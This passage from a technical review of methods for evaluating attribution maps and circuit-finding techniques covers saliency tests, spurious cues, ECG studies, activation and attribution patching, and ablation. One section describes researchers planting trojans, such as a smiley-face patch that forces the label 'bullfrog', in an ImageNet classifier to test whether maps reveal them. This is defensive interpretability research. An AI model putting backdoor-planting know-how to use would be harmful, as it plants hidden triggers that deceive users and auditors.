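| with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
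| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Linear test of each variant | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | | | |

The plain gradient has the highest combined score. SmoothGrad greatly improved the other three methods, and Reynolds and Pan credit it with reducing noise in the gradients. If noise reduction explained the improvement, SmoothGrad should have helped the plain gradient too, but it didn't.

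The baseline may be a better explanation. For the other three methods, the baseline is the most common genotype, and anyone with that genotype scores zero, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline. A variant that few people carry therefore gets a low average score even if the network responds to it strongly, and only 10–14% of people carry each planted dominant variant. SmoothGrad's noise moves everyone slightly away from the baseline, so the gradient contributes to non-carriers' scores too. Someone using Integrated Gradients on rare variants might do better to change the baseline than to add smoothing.

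The epistatic results show why it matters whether the network used the planted variants. The plain gradient found 20 of the 100 epistatic variants in the top 1% of the ranking and 28 in the top 10%. Chance alone would add about seven between those two cutoffs. We would expect this pattern if the network had learned roughly 20 of these variants and mostly ignored the rest, in which case the low recall is due to the network rather than the map. In the top 20%, recall was between 0.43 and 0.51 for all the network-based methods, more than chance would add, so some of the remaining variants may weakly influence the predictions. Reynolds and Pan don't report testing this by intervention, such as by shuffling each planted variant among the test participants and measuring how much the predictions changed.

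Precision has a similar problem. A network with about a million inputs will probably fit some decoys by chance, and a faithful map should then highlight them, but doing so lowers the map's precision. The stability figure is a median over more than half a million variants, most of which probably matter little, so it doesn't show whether the top of the ranking is stable.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

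Researchers can build a network that cannot use certain inputs, rather than checking which inputs a network uses. Rao, Böhle and Schiele do this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* with a test called DiFull. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and pass each one separately through the network's convolutional layers. Each photograph also has its own final classification step. The logit for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on any pixel in the other three, so any nonzero score that a map of that logit gives those pixels is wrong.

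This avoids the main difficulty with deletion tests, where a grey patch can still affect the output through its shape or position. The score is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, so a perfect map gets 1 and a uniform one gets 0.25. Rao and colleagues made the test harder by putting another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner.

Plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were almost perfect because the derivatives for the disconnected photographs are exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class, including the disconnected one. Suppose a feature map has one cell for each photograph, with an activation of 1 in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The derivatives are 4 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three, so their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation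 by this average and gives both cells a score of 1. Layer-CAM avoids the error by using each cell's own derivative.

Among the masking methods, occlusion did well, but RISE did badly. RISE covers many random areas at once, so it assigns importance to pixels with no influence when they share a mask with pixels that do have influence.

The ranking was very different on an ordinary grid, where one network processes all four photographs together. Grad-CAM did well, while gradient maps of the input pixels were hardly better than a uniform map. Grad-CAM's advantage came partly from explaining only the last layers of the network. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did about as well when computed at the same layer.

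The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven networks and adds LRP. LRP passes in the standard set-up, but the paper also shows that rewriting the network in an equivalent form can make LRP give high scores to pixels with no influence. This happens because LRP is not implementation invariant.

Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse check that every faithful method should pass. Passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map of random numbers confined to the correct photograph would get a perfect score. Guided backpropagation also passes, even though it can hide a feature that the network subtracts.

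### Trojans

A trojan is a rule that someone plants in a network by altering its training data, so that a particular trigger produces a chosen wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier. One of them makes the network answer "bullfrog" when a smiley-face patch appears anywhere in a picture.

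On new images, the four patch triggers worked 92–98% of the time, so the network clearly used them. Four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture worked 82–100% of the time. Four natural objects, such as a fork, worked only 31–43% of the time. A map that doesn't highlight the fork may therefore be correct for many pictures that contain one.

Casper and colleagues tested attribution maps only on the patches. They ran 16 methods on 100 images with each of two networks, and correlated each map with a mask that had ones where the patch was. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, though plain gradients and four masking or sampling methods beat it modestly on average.

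This is a poor result, given that the triggers were large and the network depended on them. But the scoring favours maps with solid blobs. A patch covers about 8% of the picture. If the network recognises the smiley face from a tenth of the patch's pixels, a perfect map of those pixels has a correlation of only 0.30 with the full square. A map that mixes positive and negative scores within the patch can do even worse. Occlusion covers whole squares, so its maps are closer to the filled shape. The comparison is good evidence that many maps don't outline the trigger, but weaker evidence that a person looking at the maps would miss the trigger.

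### Cues that nobody suspects

A person debugging a network usually has no outline to compare the map with, and may not know whether there is anything to find. Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then used four methods to make maps for networks that relied on the cue and for normal networks.

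The table shows how similar the maps for images with the tag were to an ideal map that marks only the tag. The scores are SSIM values, where 1 means identical.

| Images | Does the network rely on the tag? | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | No | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
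| Knees | No | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | No | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The scores in the first row are fairly high, but the maps of normal networks also resemble the ideal map. For dogs, the plain gradient's score is even higher when the network doesn't rely on the tag. Some of this similarity may come from large dark areas that the maps share with the ideal one, so the difference between the "yes" and "no" rows matters more than the scores. For dogs, that difference is at most 0.07. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, which agrees with the earlier watermark experiments on cats and dogs. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

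They also compared the maps of the two kinds of network on images without the tag, which may be all an unsuspecting user looks at. For hands, the similarity was 0.35–0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the rule of thumb they use, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps differed. But a user with only one network has nothing to compare its map with, and the difference doesn't show that a tag caused it.

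In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were told about possible spurious cues. For the network that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned. The maps made people a little less confident but didn't lead them to reject the network. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had been warned and saw scores from TCAV. TCAV measures a network's dependence on a concept the user names, so it can only test for cues the user already suspects.

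*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues. For gradient maps, Adebayo and colleagues' practical advice still seems sound. To check for a visible cue, the user should make maps of images that contain it, for the class the cue would favour. A user who can do that can usually also add or remove the cue and rerun the network, which gives a clearer answer.

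### Helping people predict the network

A network's own predictions can serve as the known answer, so researchers don't have to plant one. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to test whether maps help people guess a network's predictions.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images together with the network's predictions. Some also saw attribution maps, while a control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image, made without the network. Everyone then guessed the network's predictions for seven new images, without maps, so that a map couldn't reveal the answer. The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who had studied with maps divided by the accuracy of people who saw none.

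| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

An asterisk marks a significant improvement over seeing no map.

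The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen no maps. Here the maps helped people discover a shortcut. The cue was large and appeared in the pictures they studied, which may be why this result is better than those for tags and blur.

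The second network distinguished two plant families by their leaves, a task that non-experts find hard. Fine-grained gradient maps helped most, perhaps because the differences lie in details such as veins and edges. No method helped with the third network, which distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half of the pictures shown.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which parts of an image the network uses but not which features of those parts matter. A map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their length, shape or colour matters. Knowing the location helps little when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike, as they do for foxes. Their measurements of visual similarity fit this explanation, but they cover only three datasets, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the results.

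Scores on the deletion test did not predict which maps were useful. If anything, the relation was slightly negative. The test has faults, but even a perfect measure of faithfulness might not predict usefulness, because a faithful map can be too complicated for a person to learn from.

### Electrocardiograms

Textbooks define each electrocardiogram (ECG) diagnosis by a particular part of the trace, which records the heart's electrical activity, and that part could serve as a known answer for testing a map. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested attribution maps using 873,710 ECGs, each reduced to a single averaged heartbeat, from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks from different random starts, 90 in all. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then made more than 1.5 million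 maps with 12 methods.

The maps weren't scored against the textbooks, which was probably wise, because a network may identify a condition from different features than a doctor would. Sinus bradycardia, for example, is a slow heartbeat, but a single averaged beat doesn't directly show the time between beats. The networks must have identified it some other way, perhaps from the length of parts of the beat.

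Instead, they ran four tests:

- Agreement between methods was low, except among methods that work in similar ways. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP had a correlation of 0.96.
- Agreement between networks with different random starts was moderate, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. SmoothGrad had the highest (0.82) and Guided Grad-CAM the lowest (0.29).
- When they randomised the weights of one network from the top down, most maps soon lost all similarity to the originals. The similarity fell more slowly for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, and never quite reached zero.
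- When they replaced the 30% of data points that each map ranked highest, the AUROC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and 0.65 for plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP. It fell to about 0.75 for most other methods but only to 0.92 for Grad-CAM.

The results from Arends and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion that attribution methods are too unreliable for critical uses such as healthcare. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method and did best when they replaced data points, but it is one of the three methods they fault on the randomisation test. As with photographs, a faithful map may keep some similarity after randomisation, and they ran this test on only one network. They also don't report a random ranking as a control for the replacement test.

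The differences between the ten networks' maps also aren't necessarily a fault in the methods. The paper cites implementation invariance, but that principle requires identical maps only from networks that give the same output for every input, and these networks merely have similar accuracy. The differences are still a good reason not to use one network's map to discover new signs of disease.

Their clinical objection is harder to answer. A highlighted T wave, one of the bumps in an ECG trace, could mean that the network uses the wave's height, its shape or the interval that ends with it. They propose six levels of explanation, from none to an expert's reasoning, and put attribution maps at level one because the maps show only a location. Level two shows how changing the ECG would change the prediction, and level three names the feature in clinical terms.

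They recommend treating maps as exploratory, and say that anyone who uses them should justify the choice of method and test it on the task at hand. To build trust in a clinical model, they prefer testing it on other populations, using models that are interpretable by design, and generating ECGs that show what change would alter the prediction.

### From a planted case to a real one

Planted features are often easier to find than real ones. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real debugging may be much harder. Finding a planted feature therefore doesn't show that a method can find weaker ones, though a method that misses a strong, visible cue under fair scoring is unlikely to find them.

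Planted features are also simpler than real ones. Neighbouring variants in a real genome are often inherited together, so a network can divide its weight among them in many ways, as with the two thermometers. Reynolds and Pan generated their planted variants separately, so none had correlated neighbours, and they acknowledge that this leaves out much of the real complexity. Perfect recall for isolated additive variants doesn't mean a map can pick out the right variant from a correlated group.

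How many planted variants a map finds also depends on the kind of effect they have. The same plain gradient map found all of the additive variants but only 15% of the recessive ones, so a single average would misrepresent both. A researcher who expects interactions between genes should plant them in the test data at strengths realistic for the trait.

Planting cues usually changes the network, because someone has to train it on the altered data. Casper and colleagues' classifier lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images when they added the trojans. This is a minor drawback for a biologist who is training networks anyway. An auditor can plant cues only in a copy of the hospital's network, and the result applies to the original only if the two behave alike in other respects.

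A more informative test would plant the same kind of feature at many strengths, measure by intervention how much each one affects the output, and record how often the map highlights it. Suppose a map highlights nine out of ten features that change the output by 5%, but only one in ten that change it by 1%. If that map highlights nothing at a suspicious spot in a real image, a 5% effect there is unlikely, but a 1% effect is still quite possible.

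## Attributing a prediction to units inside the network

Testing units inside a network largely avoids the deletion test's problem of choosing a replacement for a removed pixel, because a researcher can give a unit the activation it has on another real input. The researcher can then rerun the rest of the network and measure how much the output changes, which gives a direct check on any score a gradient method assigns to the unit.

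Most of this work concerns language models, whose units vary in size. An attention head is a part of a layer that uses its own attention weights to copy information between tokens. An MLP block processes each token separately and contains thousands of neurons.

### Activation patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study how a language model continues "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". Their contrasting prompt has Beijing in place of Barcelona. Activation patching measures a unit's effect in four steps:

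1. Run the network on the contrasting prompt and store the unit's activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record an output, such as the logit for "Spain" minus the logit for "China".
3. Run the original prompt again with the stored activation in place of the unit's own, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the first output from the second.

If the patch reduces the difference from 4 to 1, the unit's effect is −3. This effect depends on the contrasting prompt. If that prompt used Madrid instead of Beijing, the same unit might have no effect, because Madrid and Barcelona are both in Spain. The patched network is also in a slightly unnatural state, since one unit has its Beijing value while the others keep their Barcelona values.

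Patching requires a separate run for each unit. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand runs a second, patching them all would take a month for one pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all these effects at once:

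estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × ∂output/∂activation

The derivative comes from the original run. If a unit's activation is a list of numbers, the estimate is the sum of the products. This first-order estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the old activation to the new one. Apart from the sign, it is gradient times input with the contrasting run as the baseline. Computing it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are.

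Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the units by this estimate and then patching the ones at the top. Patching shows which of those units were overestimated, but it misses any important unit whose estimate was too low for it to be patched.

### Two ways to miss an important unit

The first is saturation. Suppose a unit feeds a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and patching moves z from 10 to −10. The sigmoid falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, a change of about −1. But its slope at z = 10 is only 0.000045, so the estimate, which multiplies the slope by the change in z, is −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.0009. This happens in attention heads that give nearly all their attention to one token, because an attention weight is a sigmoid of its own score when the other scores stay fixed, and a weight near 1 is on the flat part of the curve.

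The second is cancellation. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a unit can affect the model's output directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through one later layer is −0.90, so the true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

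In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a fix for each problem and called the combined method AtP\*. For saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For cancellation, they run the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and average the absolute estimates. In the example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 1.00 instead of 0.01, which moves the unit up the ranking.

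They tested the method on language models with up to 12 billion parameters. For attention units in the largest model, the first fix produced most of the improvement. The second recovered three neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The second fix helped less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

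Kramár and colleagues also check for units that the ranking still misses. They patch random groups of the lower-ranked units and compare the groups that contain a given unit with those that don't. This puts a statistical upper limit on the effect of any missed unit.

### Replacing the gradient

Integrated Gradients can also deal with saturation, by averaging the derivative at several points between the old and new activations. For the sigmoid, five evenly spaced points (8, 4, 0, −4 and −8) give an estimate of −1.14, and twenty give −1.00. By completeness, the estimate for a single unit approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. But each unit needs its own series of runs, which takes more computation than patching the unit.

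*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs less computation, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge is a connection between two units, and its score is the change in the first unit's activation times the gradient at the second unit's input. EAP-IG moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other and computes the gradients for all units at each step. *MIB* uses five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as attribution patching. However, it doesn't follow the path of any single patch, so completeness no longer guarantees that a unit's score is right.

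Relevance patching needs only one backward pass. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient used in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. They tested the method on prompts such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Jessica". Across 100 pairs of such prompts, they correlated each method's scores with the exact effects. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with relevance patching.

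A high correlation doesn't mean the estimated effects are the right size, since doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Relevance patching also treats the attention weights as constants, so a unit that acts only by changing where a head attends gets a score of zero. The method therefore cannot solve the problem of the saturated attention weight in the example.

### Flagging and correcting bad estimates

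Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series:

correction = ½ × (second derivative) × (change in activation)²

For a unit made up of many numbers, the second derivative is a matrix, but an extra backward pass gives the correction without computing the whole matrix. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, so a high score means the estimate is doubtful.

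In the sigmoid example, the correction is −0.009 and the reliability score is 10. The score correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, but the corrected value is still only −0.010. Dividing the patch into five steps and applying the correction at each one gives −0.86.

The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads or other units with the largest true effects. The names task is the one with Michael and Jessica, and the facts task requires factual completions.

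| Network and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

The correction works well on the names task, except in Pythia-410M, where the patches are so large that a single step overshoots. It helps much less on the facts task. Integrated Gradients should approach the exact effect as the steps get finer, so an error of 40.6% after ten steps is surprising. Either the output changes very sharply somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the patches measure slightly different things. The five-step correction has almost the same error, which makes the second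 explanation somewhat more likely.

Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network after a unit was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This helps explain why correcting for one nonlinearity at a time leaves errors.

The method may not save computation. Correcting one unit takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching it takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. The reliability score also contains the correction, so calculating a unit's score already involves computing its correction. The reported saving, 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation, therefore seems to leave out the computation needed for the scores. The method would be more useful with a fast way to estimate the scores for all units at once.

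Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026) take a simpler approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They observe that on a single prompt, most estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. They patch a small sample of units, spread evenly from low to high estimates, and add the sample's median error to the estimate of every unit they haven't patched. If the sample's errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, they add 0.02, and the one extreme error has no influence.

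They use the rest of their budget to patch the units with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17–26% lower than when they used the same time only to patch the units with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the units with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

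Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so Zhang and colleagues used earlier prompts to correct each attention head's average effect. This reduced the error by 75–79% on factual completions in two models, but increased it by 52% on the names task in one of them. Where the correction helps, they project that it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the work of setting it up.

These corrections matter most to someone who needs accurate effects for all units. Someone who only wants to find the most important ones can rank the units by attribution patching and then patch those at the top of the list. On single prompts, this found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, as did the corrected method.

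### When a circuit is faithful

A circuit is a set of units and connections that is supposed to account for how a network performs a task. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour when everything outside it has been patched. Mueller and colleagues define this as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and the contrasting one. For m(circuit), everything outside the circuit takes its value from the contrasting prompt, and for m(nothing), everything does. If m is 4 for the full network, −2 for nothing and 2.5 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

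A prediction can have more than one faithful circuit. For example, max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at (1, 1), and still equals 1 if one input is replaced with a contrasting value of zero. Each input alone is therefore a perfectly faithful circuit, but neither circuit shows that the other input would also be enough.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts of the network that push the output away from the right answer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues therefore has two scores, both computed from circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so values above 1 raise the score further. The distance is the area between that curve and 1, so it is 0 when faithfulness is 1 at every size.

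Circuits with less than a tenth of the connections cover only a tenth of the range over which these areas are computed, so the scores depend mostly on large circuits, even though small ones are easier to study.

### Standings on the benchmark

In the original results, EAP-IG did best on average. Edin, Christensen and colleagues later reported higher performance ratios for a method called GIM (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025). All columns except the average are for the names task.

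| Method | Ratio, GPT-2 | Ratio, Qwen-2.5 | Average ratio, all tasks and models | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.13 | | |

GIM was about level with EAP-IG on distance. Its average ratio of 2.13 means its circuits favoured the right answer about twice as strongly as the full network did. This helps find the parts that support an answer, but the circuits do not closely match the full network.

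On Qwen-2.5, attribution patching's ratio was no better than chance, but its distance was much better than that of random connections. The distance test ranks connections by the absolute values of their scores, so attribution patching probably found many of the important connections but often misidentified whether they helped or hurt the answer.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, since it is slow, and partly because it patches one connection at a time, while a circuit test patches many together.

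In an example from Edin and colleagues, an attention head divides its attention equally between two tokens with the value 1 and ignores a third with the value 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the attention score of either of the first two tokens, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. Patching either score alone therefore shows no effect, and the gradient for each is also zero, even though removing both scores reduces the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this shift in attention self-repair, and they found it in every input they examined.

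GIM is designed to estimate the effect of removing such scores together. During the backward pass, it spreads the attention weights more evenly so the gradients no longer cancel. Its results fit this aim. GIM does well on the benchmark, which patches many connections together, but Zhang and Wang found it worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when they compared its scores with the effects of patching single units.

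### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

Even a faithful circuit can be relatively uninformative about a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same units recur across examples of a task and whether they matter more for that task than for others. They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these sets.

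The third column below gives the share of a typical example's units that belonged to the task's circuit. The last column gives how much more accuracy a task lost from removing its own circuit than from removing another task's.

| Units | Method | Share in the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
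| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, but removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks almost as much as the task itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks probably do work that almost any task needs. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from example to example. Errors in the scores may explain some of this inconsistency, because a small error can move a neuron into or out of the top 10%.

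The circuits also depended heavily on the method. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher who finds that two tasks share a circuit should therefore repeat the analysis with another method before concluding that the network solves them the same way.

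In OLMo-2-1B, the share of recurring units peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined, so greater consistency does not always mean a network is better trained.

The choice of contrasting prompts can change a circuit too. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) search for circuits without such prompts. They compute gradients with respect to the network's weights for several paraphrases of each prompt, then look for units whose gradients share the same main directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, their circuits did about as well as, or better than, those from attribution patching and EAP-IG. They still tested the circuits with contrasting activations, so the scores depend on the choice of contrast.

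### Checking a map of the input

Examining internal units can also show that a map of the input is misleading. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) asked whether the pixels that give a map a good insertion score restore the prediction through the same internal channels the network used for the original image.

They set channels near the end of an image network to zero, one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced the predicted probability. They stopped when the probability had fallen below half its original value. With these channels still at zero, they repeated the insertion test.

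Maps optimised directly for the insertion score kept about 79–82% of it after the same removal, while the full image kept less than half of its probability. The selected pixels must therefore have produced much of the prediction through other channels. These maps had the best insertion scores of all the methods tested, so a high insertion score shows that the chosen pixels can produce the prediction, but not that the network used them in the same way when given the whole image.

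### Memorisation and reliance on single units

Removing units can also reveal overfitting. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained image networks on data with different shares of shuffled labels. As they set more units to zero, in random order, accuracy on the training data fell faster in networks that had memorised shuffled labels than in those trained on the true ones.

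Their explanation is that memorising many unrelated answers uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something its answers depend on.

The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best kept their accuracy longer as units were removed than the five that generalised worst.

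In another experiment, they trained 192 networks with 96 combinations of settings. The area under each network's removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with its test accuracy. When they used this area to choose among 48 random combinations, the choice was among the best five 83% of the time, and its test accuracy averaged one percentage point below the best. In a small network trained on digits, the area began to fall when the test loss began to diverge from the training loss. The area could therefore help researchers decide when to stop training if they have no data to spare for validation.

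Dropout protected memorising networks against losing units, but only up to the share of units it had switched off during training. A network can get this protection by keeping a few copies of the same information. Batch normalisation made networks clearly less dependent on single units.

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. Their selectivity index is

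(a − b)/(a + b)

where a is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the more selective units tended to matter less, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and the damage from removal. A unit that responds only to cats may look like the network's cat detector, but it takes a patch or removal to find out whether the network depends on it.

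Later work gives reasons to be careful about using the removal curve to test for overfitting. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) found that none of eight single-number measures of a network, such as the size of the function it computes, predicted generalisation consistently across settings. The correlation of 0.914 comes from one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere. Self-repair also complicates the test, because a network may withstand the loss of a unit it normally uses if other units can take over.

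Morcos and colleagues also didn't compare attribution maps, so their results don't show that networks less dependent on single units have better maps. Someone with validation data can measure overfitting more directly by testing accuracy on that data, and can also use the removal curve to compare networks that predict equally well.
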